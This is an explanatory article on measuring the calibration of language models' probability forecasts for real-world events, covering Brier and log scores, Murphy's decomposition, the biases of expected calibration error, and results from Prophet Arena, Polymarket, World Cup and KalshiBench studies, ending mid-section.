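# Calibration of language-model probability forecasts for real-world events

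## What is a calibrated forecast, and how is calibration measured?

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the forecast events happen. A weather service that forecasts a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated at that level if it rains on about seventy of them. Meteorologists have checked their forecasts this way since at least the middle of the twentieth century, and psychologists later did the same for human judgment. In the 2020s, researchers began to apply the check to large language models, which are programs trained on text to predict the text that comes next. When asked, such a model will give a probability for an election, a court ruling or next month's inflation figure.

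Whether to trust a model's probability forecast depends partly on the model's calibration and partly on whether its forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Most published comparisons between models and people report a single score that mixes the two. Separating them requires some definitions and a little arithmetic.

### Questions, forecasts and forecasters

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for an event that will either happen or not. To check the forecast, the question must be worded precisely enough that readers would agree afterwards on the answer. An example from Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people submit forecasts, is whether the price of Brent crude will pass $140 a barrel by a given date. A question is resolved once the outcome is known and an administrator has recorded it. Metaculus marks a question ambiguous if reports of what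 happened conflict, and annuls it if events overturn one of its assumptions. Neither kind counts toward anyone's score, so calibration figures describe only events that people could word precisely and settle clearly.

A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events it calls 30% likely happen, and likewise for every other probability. This is the usual definition, and it comes from the statistician Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. Calibration is a property of a long record, so a single 70% forecast for an event that doesn't happen is little evidence of poor calibration. Dawid also proved that a coherent Bayesian (someone whose probabilities obey the rules of probability and who updates them by those rules) always expects to be well calibrated. A forecaster's belief in its own calibration is therefore weak evidence, and calibration has to be judged from the record of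 outcomes.

An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. For example, only 80% of the events they call 95% likely happen, and 20% of those they call 5% likely do. An underconfident forecaster gives probabilities too close to 50% or to the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen. A forecaster can also give probabilities that are too high, or too low, across the whole scale, which is a different problem from overconfidence and has a different remedy. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau that were too high at nearly every level. It rained in half of the cases where the forecast was 80% or more, in 40% of those where it was between 60% and 79%, and in only 10% of those where it was between 20% and 39%.

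Much of the research on language-model calibration studies a model's confidence that its answer to an exam question or a mathematics problem is correct. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this differs from forecasting events. A mathematics problem involves no chance, so a perfect system would answer it correctly with 100% confidence. Many future events do involve chance, so even a perfect forecaster would have to give some of them a probability of 60%. The same measure can also mean different things in the two tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of models' confidence, reports the average of stated probability minus outcome and treats a positive value as overconfidence. That works for confidence in answers, but for event forecasts the average detects a lean toward Yes or No. The forecaster above, whose 95% forecasts come true 80% of the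 time and whose 5% forecasts come true 20% of the time, would get an average of zero if both forecasts were equally common.

Studies of model forecasts usually set them beside people, who come in several forms.

- A crowd median is the middle value of many individuals' forecasts on one question. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight.
- A market price is the price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. On an exchange such as Kalshi or Polymarket, a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%, after a small correction for fees.
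- A superforecaster is a person selected for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, the project had not set out to find such people.
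- A Pro forecaster is someone whom Metaculus chooses and pays because of a strong record on the platform.

Two kinds of language model matter here. A base model is trained only to predict text. A preference-tuned model, such as the chat assistants most people use, is trained further on human or model judgments of which answers are better.

### The Brier score and the log score

Write $p_i$ for the forecast probability of event $i$, and $y_i$ for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over $N$ events the Brier score is the mean squared difference:

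$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier originally added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores ran from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.

The squaring has a purpose. Suppose an event has a true chance $q$ and the forecaster says $p$. The expected score is

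$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term is outside the forecaster's control, and the first is smallest when $p=q$, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Many natural-looking scores lack it, including one example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a score equal to the probability placed on the correct outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, an honest forecast of 17% earns an average of 0.72 under that rule, while a dishonest forecast of 5% earns 0.80.

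The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened:

$$\text{Log score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Higher log scores are better, and the maximum is 0. The log score is also proper (on the die question, the honest 17% scores better on average than either 5% or 30%), but it penalizes extreme errors far more heavily. Metaculus calculates that raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens scores negative infinity, so Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

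Neither score means much without a reference point. A forecaster who knows only the base rate $b$ and always forecasts it gets a Brier score of $b(1-b)$, which is below 0.25 unless $b$ is one half. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, drew 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket and found that this constant forecast scored 0.216 on the later questions. A model that scores 0.21 on those questions is clearly better than a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25, but it has used almost no information from the wording of the individual questions.

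Some papers use "accuracy" to mean the share of correct yes-or-no calls after rounding every forecast above 50% to Yes and every forecast below it to No. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, shows that this rounding discards information. If an event has a true chance of 60%, forecasts of 60% and 100% both round to Yes, which is right 60% of the time, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40. In what follows, accuracy means overall closeness to the outcomes, as measured by the Brier score or the log score.

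### Taking the Brier score apart

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score is the sum of three terms with separate meanings. Group the forecasts by the probability given. Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ forecasts of probability $p_k$, let $o_k$ be the share of those events that happened, and let $b$ be the base rate over the whole set. Then, in the form that Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, sets out,

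$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-b)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Calibration error is the squared gap between the forecast probability and how often the events happened, averaged over the groups. Discrimination measures how much that frequency differs between groups. It is subtracted, so more discrimination lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so no forecaster can change it. Murphy called calibration error "reliability" and discrimination "resolution", and many papers still use those names. A high "reliability" figure therefore means that the forecasts are poorly calibrated.

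The machine-learning literature mostly uses a cousin of the first term, the expected calibration error, or ECE. Models rarely repeat exactly the same probability often enough to form groups, so the analyst sorts the forecasts into $M$ bins, commonly ten of equal width (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), and takes the average absolute gap:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\left|\bar p_m-\bar y_m\right|$$

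where $\bar p_m$ is the mean forecast in bin $m$ and $\bar y_m$ the share of its events that happened.

Now take 100 events and a forecaster who uses only two probabilities.

| Forecast | Events | Happened | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% | none |

Altogether 45 of the 100 events happened, so the base rate is 0.45. The terms are:

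- calibration error: 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.005
- discrimination: 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.45)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.45)² = 0.0625
- uncertainty: 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475

That gives a Brier score of 0.005 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.19. Averaging the squared errors directly gives the same result. The 75 forecasts on the right side have a squared error of 0.04 each and the 25 on the wrong side have 0.64 each, so the average is (75 × 0.04 + 25 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.19. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

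A reliability diagram plots the same record, with the forecast probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side, both from 0 to 1. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. This forecaster has two points. The one at 0.2 across and 0.2 up is on the diagonal, and the one at 0.8 across and 0.7 up is 0.1 below it, which indicates overconfidence. Overconfidence puts points below the diagonal on the right-hand side of the diagram and above it on the left, so an overconfident forecaster's curve is flatter than the diagonal and an underconfident one's is steeper. Each of the two points is 0.25 from a horizontal line drawn at the base rate, 0.45, and squaring that distance gives the discrimination of 0.0625.

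Siegert explains the terms without geometry. If each forecast is replaced with the frequency that its group turned out to have, 80% becomes 70% and 20% stays the same. The Brier score falls from 0.19 to 0.185, and the difference of 0.005 is the calibration error, the loss that relabelling the forecaster's numbers would have removed. The constant base-rate forecast scores 0.2475, and the difference of 0.0625 between that and the corrected forecasts' score is the discrimination. Relabelling cannot improve discrimination, so a forecaster who cannot tell the likely events from the unlikely ones needs better information or better reasoning. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert likewise write that statistical correction of weather models can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

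The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only if all forecasts in a group are identical. If an analyst bins forecasts of 71%, 74% and 78% together and uses their mean, there is a small remainder, so published terms may not quite sum to the published Brier score.

### Calibration without accuracy, and the reverse

Calibration error made up only 0.005 of the 0.19 total in that example. This is typical enough that a ranking by Brier score is mostly a ranking by discrimination, and it can be the reverse of a ranking by calibration. An appendix to the Prophet Arena paper gives an example in which two events have true chances of 90% and 10%. Alice forecasts 100% and 0%, while Bob forecasts 50% for both. Over many such pairs, half of the events that Bob calls 50% likely happen, so Bob's ECE is zero. Alice's is 0.10, since the events that Alice calls certain happen only 90% of the time.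 But Alice's expected Brier score is 0.10, which is better than Bob's 0.25, because Bob's forecasts don't distinguish the likely event from the unlikely one.

The Brier score puts Alice far ahead of Bob, but under the log score she loses outright, because a single failure of an event she called certain gives her a score of negative infinity. If she keeps to Metaculus's limits and says 99.9% and 0.1%, her expected log score is −0.692, practically level with Bob's −0.693.

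Two forecasters can also have the same Brier score on the same events but quite different calibration. Of the 100 events in the table, 45 happened. Suppose a second forecaster gives 100% to seven of them, all of which happen, 0% to seventeen, none of which happen, and 50% to the remaining 76, of which 38 happen. Each probability matches how often those events happen, so the calibration error and the ECE are both zero. The Brier score is 76 × 0.25 ÷ 100 = 0.19, the same as the first forecaster's. The first forecaster is somewhat better at separating events that happen from those that don't, but its probabilities are too extreme. So even if a model matches a human crowd on the Brier score, events that either one gives an 80% chance may happen more or less often than 80% of the time.

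Whether poor calibration matters when the overall score is the same or better depends on how the forecast is used. Discrimination is enough for picking the more likely of two outcomes, but the size of the probability matters when deciding how much to stake. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a cautious bettor at even odds who can follow one of two forecasters. The first gives only 0% or 100% and is nearly always right. The second is perfectly calibrated but gives 67% on three quarters of occasions and 0% on the rest, for a Brier score of 0.167, far worse than the first's. A bettor who takes the first forecaster literally will put everything on each bet and eventually lose it all, while one who follows the second will hedge and come out ahead. The example makes the extreme assumption that ruin is infinitely bad, and Yang and colleagues concede that a bettor indifferent to risk would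 prefer the first forecaster. A sensible bettor would also learn not to take "100%" literally, but that amounts to recalibrating the forecasts, which requires knowing the forecaster's record.

### What is wrong with ECE

ECE averages absolute gaps, while the first term of Murphy's decomposition averages squared gaps, so the worked example gives 0.05 for ECE and 0.005 for Murphy's term. A footnote in the same paper treats the two as the same. The error is harmless there, but subtracting ECE from a Brier score does not leave a measure of discrimination.

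Chance is a more serious problem. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a bin of 30 forecasts at 70%, 21 of the events happen on average, but the count varies with a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 2.5 events, which is 8.4 percentage points of observed frequency. The average distance from 70%, ignoring its sign, is about 6.6 points. Because ECE takes absolute values, a bin that comes out too high does not cancel one that comes out too low. With ten bins of 30 forecasts spread evenly over the probability scale, the expected ECE is close to 0.06 for a forecaster whose true calibration error is zero. With 300 forecasts in each bin, it is still nearly 0.02.

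In Prophet Arena, the ECEs of five representative models range from about 0.04 to 0.07. The benchmark covers more than 72,000 yes-or-no markets, which should reduce noise, though many belong to the same event and so are not independent. In a tournament of a few hundred questions, ECE differences of that size could easily be luck. Even the worked example is inconclusive, because a forecaster whose 80% forecasts were perfectly calibrated would see 35 or fewer of 50 events happen about 6% of the time.

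Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this effect by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They generated data from a perfectly calibrated model, with confidence scores similar to those of a well-known image classifier, and computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins over a million simulated samples. With samples of 200, ECE was systematically large even though the true calibration error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models.

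Wide bins can hide errors by averaging them out. If events called 60% likely happen 70% of the time, and events called 90% likely happen 80% of the time, a single bin from 50% to 100% with equal numbers of each has a mean forecast and an observed frequency of 75%, so it shows no error. Using more, narrower bins reveals such errors but leaves fewer forecasts in each, so chance inflates the result. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and that ECE from a finite sample can be either too low or too high. For small samples and well-calibrated forecasters, it is usually too high.

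Language models make expected calibration error (ECE) more sensitive to the choice of bins because they tend to state round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the confidence that GPT-5.2 stated in its answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Most of the values were 90, 95 or 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge moved many answers into a different bin, and the ECE with 10 bins differed from the ECE with 20 by up to about 13% in relative terms. A difference of that size can change the ranking of models with similar ECEs, though it is too small to make a badly calibrated model look well calibrated.

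The bias also varies between forecasters. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derived it for a squared version of ECE and found that, for classifiers that are right at least half the time, the bias shrinks as accuracy rises. Event forecasts show a similar effect. Across thirty perfectly calibrated forecasts of 95%, the share of events that happen differs from 95% by about 3 points on average, while for thirty forecasts of 70% the average difference is 6.6 points. A forecaster who can justifiably give more extreme probabilities therefore gets a lower ECE without being better calibrated, so ECE partly reflects accuracy even though it is meant to measure calibration separately.

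Binned estimates of calibration error can be improved in several ways. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of forecasts rather than equal widths. They pair these with an estimator that either subtracts the expected bias or adds bins only as long as the observed frequencies keep rising with the forecasts. *ConfidenceBench* also reports a smoothed version without bin edges. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a correction to the forecasts on one part of the data and measures the improvement on another, so a poor fit can only lower the estimate. This replaces an upward bias with a downward one, which is arguably better when the aim is to show that forecasts are miscalibrated.

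Murphy's decomposition has the same problem, because an analyst computes it from the same finite record. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the terms from a sample make the score attainable through recalibration look better than it is. In the bin of thirty 70% forecasts, chance alone produces an expected squared gap of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 30, or 0.007, which is more than the calibration error of the whole worked example. The most useful number to report alongside any calibration figure is probably the value that chance alone would produce. Anyone who has the list of forecasts can estimate it by drawing random outcomes with the stated probabilities, computing the ECE, and repeating this a few thousand times. If the model's actual ECE falls well inside the resulting range, the data give no reason to call the model miscalibrated, though with few questions they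 also give little reason to call it calibrated.

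## How well do language models' probabilities match what happens?

Researchers began checking language models' event forecasts for calibration before ChatGPT existed. In 2022 Zou and colleagues released Autocast, a collection of forecasting questions with accompanying news articles. Yang and colleagues cite it as their example of a benchmark that focused on calibration, but Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) object in *Introducing FORECAST* that its confidence estimates had no particular connection with forecasting. The models tested on Autocast are long obsolete, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

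In measurements on more recent models, the gap between forecast probability and observed frequency is typically about 3 to 10 percentage points when the model is given a market price and about 10 to 20 points when it isn't. These ranges come from different questions and different models, so they are only a rough guide.

### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena takes 20 unresolved events a day from Kalshi. An event is a question, such as who will win the NBA championship, with one or more yes-or-no markets, such as one for each team. GPT-4o searches the web for relevant news. Every model receives the same news summaries and the same snapshot of Kalshi prices, and states a probability for each market. The models forecast again halfway to the event's close, then halfway through the remaining time, and so on. Yang and colleagues dropped forecasts from the last three hours before resolution, because by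 then access to breaking news matters more than reasoning.

The published results cover 72,136 markets across 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. They include 23 models, counting a model once for each reasoning setting it ran at. Reasoning here means the working a model writes out before it answers. The table shows a selection of these results, in order of ECE.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
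|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.030 | 0.188 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.036 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.041 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.042 | 0.184 |
| Grok-4 | 0.043 | 0.189 |
| GPT-4o | 0.058 | 0.198 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.061 | 0.201 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 0.067 | 0.197 |
| Market price | 0.069 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 0.073 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.118 | 0.234 |
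| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.165 | 0.303 |

GPT-5's probabilities at high reasoning effort differed from the observed frequencies by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 for GPT-4o, the median model. Eighteen of the 23 models had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the market price. Only GPT-5 at high effort had a clearly lower Brier score than the market price, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

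Some of a 3-point or 4-point error could be luck. If all 72,136 markets were independent and the forecasts were spread evenly across the probability scale, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an ECE of about 0.004 by chance. If the markets within each event rise and fall together, so that each event counts as only one observation, the figure is about 0.027. So o3 might be almost perfectly calibrated or measurably miscalibrated, and the ranking of the leading models is unreliable. On a random subset of 100 events that Yang and colleagues used for follow-up experiments, GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.020 and Grok-4 had one of 0.117, although the two are nearly level on the full set. Luck is unlikely to explain the errors of 12 to 17 points for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B on a set this large.

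The best and worst models differ mostly at the ends of the scale. The reliability diagrams for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 look similar in the middle, but o3 is almost always right when it gives a probability below 10% or above 90%, and DeepSeek-R1 is wrong much more often. Models use those two bins frequently, so errors there contribute heavily to the ECE. DeepSeek-R1's errors in them are almost certainly due to overconfidence. In the lowest bin, for example, forecasts that average 3% can't be much too high, so a large error means they were too low.

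Forecasts get better Brier scores as the resolution date approaches, but this improvement may come entirely from better discrimination, so it is not evidence that calibration improves with time. Several leading models score better than the market price when the event is still far off, and the market overtakes them near the end because traders react to news faster.

A bigger reservation is that 76% of the events were sports, with 8% entertainment, 7% politics and 9% everything else. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with sports reduced to half and then a quarter of the events, and the five models they highlight kept the same order. They did this only for Brier scores, so the ECE figures mostly reflect sports forecasts by models that could see the betting price.

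### Why the market price has a high calibration error

Oddly, the market price is worse calibrated than most of the models that were given it, even though its Brier score is among the best. Yang and colleagues don't explain why.

Part of the answer may be a real bias in the prices. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *The Economics of the Kalshi Prediction Market*, examined transactions in over 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that cheap contracts win far less often than buyers need to break even after fees, while expensive contracts win often enough to yield a small profit. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias. On a reliability diagram it looks like underconfidence, with low prices too high and high prices too low. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and also found underconfident prices, most persistently in political markets.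 Politics is too small a share of Prophet Arena for that pattern to explain much of the 0.069. Le also found that calibration varies with the time to resolution and the size of the trade, so prices may be better calibrated on one set of contracts than on another.

The way the scores are averaged may also matter. Prophet Arena's Brier score is averaged within each event first, so every event counts equally, but its ECE formula pools all the markets. Events have about 53 markets on average. In an event with fifty possible winners, nearly all the contracts lose, and probably few people trade the ones with almost no chance. The recorded price of such a contract may come from an old trade or a seller's optimistic asking price. A 7-cent contract that never pays out contributes a squared error of only 0.005 but a gap of 7 points, so many such contracts would raise the ECE and barely change the Brier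 score.

This second explanation is a guess, and a reliability diagram of the market prices would be a good test of it. Until someone settles the question, the models' lower ECE is weak evidence that they estimate uncertainty better than traders do, because a model that is given the market price could achieve a lower ECE just by slightly reducing the probabilities of unlikely outcomes.

### What happens without news or prices

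Li and colleagues gave six models only the wording of each of their 3,000 Polymarket questions. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, and two sizes of the older open-weight model Qwen2.5. About half the questions resolved on or after June 30, 2025, and these serve as the test of forecasting. The test is imperfect for Sonnet 4.6, because its training data ran to January 2026 and could have included some of the outcomes.

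On the later questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, better than the 0.216 scored by a constant base-rate forecast. The larger Qwen model's score of 0.210 was not statistically distinguishable from the base-rate forecast's, and the smaller Qwen model's score of 0.234 was worse.

Li and colleagues also took the Brier score of Opus apart. (They do not name the version, but the total is closest to that of Opus 4.6.)

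| Component | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved from June 30, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Discrimination | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Opus's calibration error of 0.012 is an average of squared gaps between its probabilities and the observed frequencies. The square root is 0.11, so its probabilities were off by something like 11 percentage points, compared with perhaps 4 for good models in Prophet Arena. This overstates the difference, because the root of an average square is never smaller than the average absolute gap, but probably not by enough to remove it. Chance can't account for Opus's error, since a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of about 0.001 with 1,500 forecasts in ten bins.

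Even so, poor calibration hurt Opus's score less than weak discrimination did. Removing the calibration error completely would have lowered the score from 0.193 to 0.181. The remaining 0.181 is the gap between Opus's discrimination, 0.034, and the maximum possible, 0.215.

Opus's calibration error was about twice as large on the older events in the first column, which is a little surprising because its training data may have covered them. It did better at separating the events that happened from those that didn't. Partial information about outcomes in the training data might raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy. However, the confidence intervals for the two calibration errors overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

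Comparing Opus with Prophet Arena can't isolate the effect of the missing information, because the questions, models and platform also differ. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, come closer to isolating the effect of the price. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, to forecast by rewarding good Brier scores. They then tested it on 265 later Polymarket questions with market prices between 10% and 90% at the time of the forecast. The model could search the web, with filters to remove anything from after that date. Its ECE figures before and after training are as follows.

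| Information available | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Search and market price | 0.099 | 0.065 |
| Search only | 0.185 | 0.128 |
| Neither | 0.170 | 0.103 |

Hiding the price nearly doubled the calibration error, both before and after training. Web search did not visibly improve calibration. The error was slightly lower without it, but that difference is well within the noise. With about 26 forecasts in each of ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected calibration error of around 0.06 by chance alone, so the trained model with access to the price can't be distinguished from a perfectly calibrated one. Missing forecasts complicate the search-only comparison, because the untrained model submitted a forecast on only 79% of the questions and the trained model on practically all of them.

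Prophet Arena reports a similar experiment on its subset of 100 events, but only in Brier scores. Models given prices alone did almost as well as models given prices and news, and models given neither did worst. Adding news to prices mainly made the results less variable. Both experiments suggest that prices supply most of the information the models need, which is a reason to check whether a model was given prices when its calibration looks good.

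### Models released in 2026

Tests of newer models have been much smaller. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok in Expert Mode. About a day before each of the tournament's 104 matches, they asked each assistant for the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. All four could search the web, including for betting odds. The researchers computed ECE using only the outcome each assistant rated most likely, which is a narrower test than checking all three probabilities.

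Gemini had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) at 0.068, followed by Grok at 0.097, ChatGPT at 0.111 and Claude at 0.116, but Gemini had the worst Brier score of the four. All four were underconfident: the outcomes they favoured happened more often than they forecast.

These figures look worse than Prophet Arena's, but they come from only 104 matches, and with so few, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.08 by chance. The evidence for underconfidence is somewhat stronger. If favoured outcomes happened more often than forecast at every probability level, as Ding and colleagues describe, the ECE equals the difference between how often those outcomes happened and their average forecast probability. That difference is 11 or 12 percentage points for ChatGPT and Claude, with a standard error of about 5. However, the four assistants' results are not independent,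 because they favoured the same outcome in 92% of matches. Favourites also won more often that month than bookmakers' odds implied. Sides given a chance of around 48% won 62% of the time, and sides given around 62% won 78% of the time, so a forecaster who followed the odds would also have looked underconfident.

Forecasts made without a market price look quite different. Afifi and colleagues hid the price and put their 265 questions to two Gemini models (3.6 Flash and 3.1 Pro) and two Claude models (Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5). All four had a higher ECE than the smaller Qwen model the team had trained, which scored 0.128, and their calibration errors were at least twice what chance would explain. Opus had a Brier score of 0.256 and the other three scored between 0.273 and 0.286, all worse than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. The team deliberately chose hard questions, on which traders were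 undecided, but the market price still scored 0.189.

Neither study includes the models that came out in the autumn of 2026.

### Overconfident or underconfident?

Without the price, the models in Afifi and colleagues' test gave probabilities too extreme for what they knew, as their Brier scores above 0.25 show. Moving every forecast to 50% would have brought the score to exactly 0.25. Because the score is a quadratic function of how far the forecasts move, moving each one halfway to 50% would also have improved it. Opus 4.5's score was too close to 0.25 to be sure, but the evidence is stronger for the other three models. A general lean toward Yes or No could explain some of this, as well as overconfidence at both ends.

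The results on KalshiBench, the benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), also suggest overconfidence, and are much worse than Prophet Arena's. The World Cup results suggest underconfidence, and at first glance so does Prophet Arena's comparison of the models' probabilities with the market's. Among markets that resolved Yes, most models usually gave a lower probability than the price implied, and Llama 4 Scout did so even when the price implied near certainty. Yang and colleagues call this conservatism.

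That comparison is hard to interpret because it leaves out the markets that resolved No, so a model that gave lower probabilities everywhere would produce the same result. It is also hard to reconcile with the ECE figures. If Kalshi prices are already underconfident, even more cautious models should be worse calibrated than the market, but most of them were better calibrated.

There is also some evidence that models are too confident in Yes. Yang and colleagues asked five models for the probability of Yes and, separately, for the probability of No, then averaged the first with one minus the second. This lowered the ECE of four models by between 0.005 and 0.018, which they interpret as a sign of overconfidence in Yes. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Averaging two answers to the same question also removes some random error, and the experiment used the same 100 events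 on which Grok-4's ECE was nearly three times its usual size.

Whether models are overconfident or underconfident probably depends on the information they are given. Models given a market price stay near it and tend to be slightly underconfident, while models that have to work out the probability themselves tend to be overconfident. DeepSeek-R1 is a clear exception, since it was badly overconfident at extreme probabilities despite having the price. The question-only study can't show whether models were overconfident or underconfident, because Murphy's calibration term squares the gaps between forecasts and outcomes and so loses their sign.

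### Newer models and longer reasoning

Within Prophet Arena, newer models are somewhat better calibrated, but not consistently. Among OpenAI's general-purpose models, ECE fell from 0.058 for GPT-4o to 0.053 for GPT-4.1 and 0.042 for GPT-5 at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had an ECE of 0.079, and its successor, with reasoning off, had 0.073. But o4-mini had twice the ECE of o3, and Claude Opus 4.1 had a higher ECE than the smaller and slightly older Sonnet 4. These values changed so much between the full set and the subset that only the broad trend deserves much weight.

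Longer reasoning did not consistently improve models' probabilities. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 had a slightly lower ECE but a slightly worse Brier score than with high reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved slightly on both measures with reasoning on. The largest difference was between DeepSeek's V3, with an ECE of 0.061, and R1, with 0.165. DeepSeek made R1 by training the base version of V3 to reason at length. But this is one pair of models from one company, and o3, which also reasons at length, had the best calibration of all, so the cause is more likely something particular to R1 than reasoning in general.

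Newer Claude versions did no better in the question-only study either, though it compared Brier scores. Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.017), and Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly. The only clear improvement was from the smaller Qwen model to the larger, at 0.024. Li and colleagues conclude that greater capability helps weak models but stops helping once a model reaches the level of the Claude group. This result may not hold for models that can search, because there may be little more for a better model to extract from the question alone.

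### Dates and quantities

All of these measurements concern events with a fixed set of outcomes. Many other forecasts are of a date or an amount. For those, calibration means that when a forecaster gives many ranges and assigns each an 80% probability of containing the true value, about 80% of them do.

FOReCAst, the benchmark that Yuan and colleagues built, includes questions of this kind. It has more than 2,200 resolved Metaculus questions, of which 1,758 are yes-or-no, 349 ask for a quantity and 139 for a date. It doesn't check how often ranges contain the outcome, however. It compares the model's confidence with a target that Yuan and colleagues derive from the Metaculus crowd. If the crowd's last forecast gave probability $P$ to what turned out to be the right answer, the target for a yes-or-no question is

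$$C=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\log_2(2P)}}$$

This target equals 0.5 when the crowd was at 50%, but only 0.73 when the crowd was certain and right. A model that was also certain and right would be penalized for differing from it. The paper calls the average squared difference from this target a modified Brier score, which isn't comparable with any Brier score above.

For dates and quantities, the benchmark turns each confidence into a bell curve around the predicted value and measures the distance between the model's curve and the crowd-based one, so lower scores are better. On dates, twelve of the thirteen models scored between 0.96 and 1.00, close to the worst possible, and the other scored 0.82 on four questions. Scores on quantities ranged from 0.57 to 0.86.

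FOReCAst tested models that were small and old even in 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with about 7 billion parameters, so we can't infer from their failure on dates how current models would do. A good score would not have shown calibration in the ordinary sense either, because the target comes from the crowd's forecast. FOReCAst does not show whether a current model's 80% ranges for quantities such as next year's inflation contain the answer 80% of the time.

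## What can make a model look better or worse calibrated than it is?

KalshiBench produced some of the worst calibration figures for recent models, but much of the error comes from a misunderstanding about what the models' numbers meant. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (December 2025), Lukas Nel gave five models 300 resolved Kalshi questions, with only the question and its resolution criteria. ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Nel concluded that all five models were overconfident, that extended reasoning made calibration worse, and that only Claude beat a constant base-rate forecast.

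### KalshiBench and the meaning of "confidence"

Each model had to answer yes or no and then give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that answers "no" and is 90% sure should therefore write 10. But it could easily write 90, especially because the prompt ends with an instruction about confidence in one's own answer: if the model is 70% confident, it should be correct about 70% of the time.

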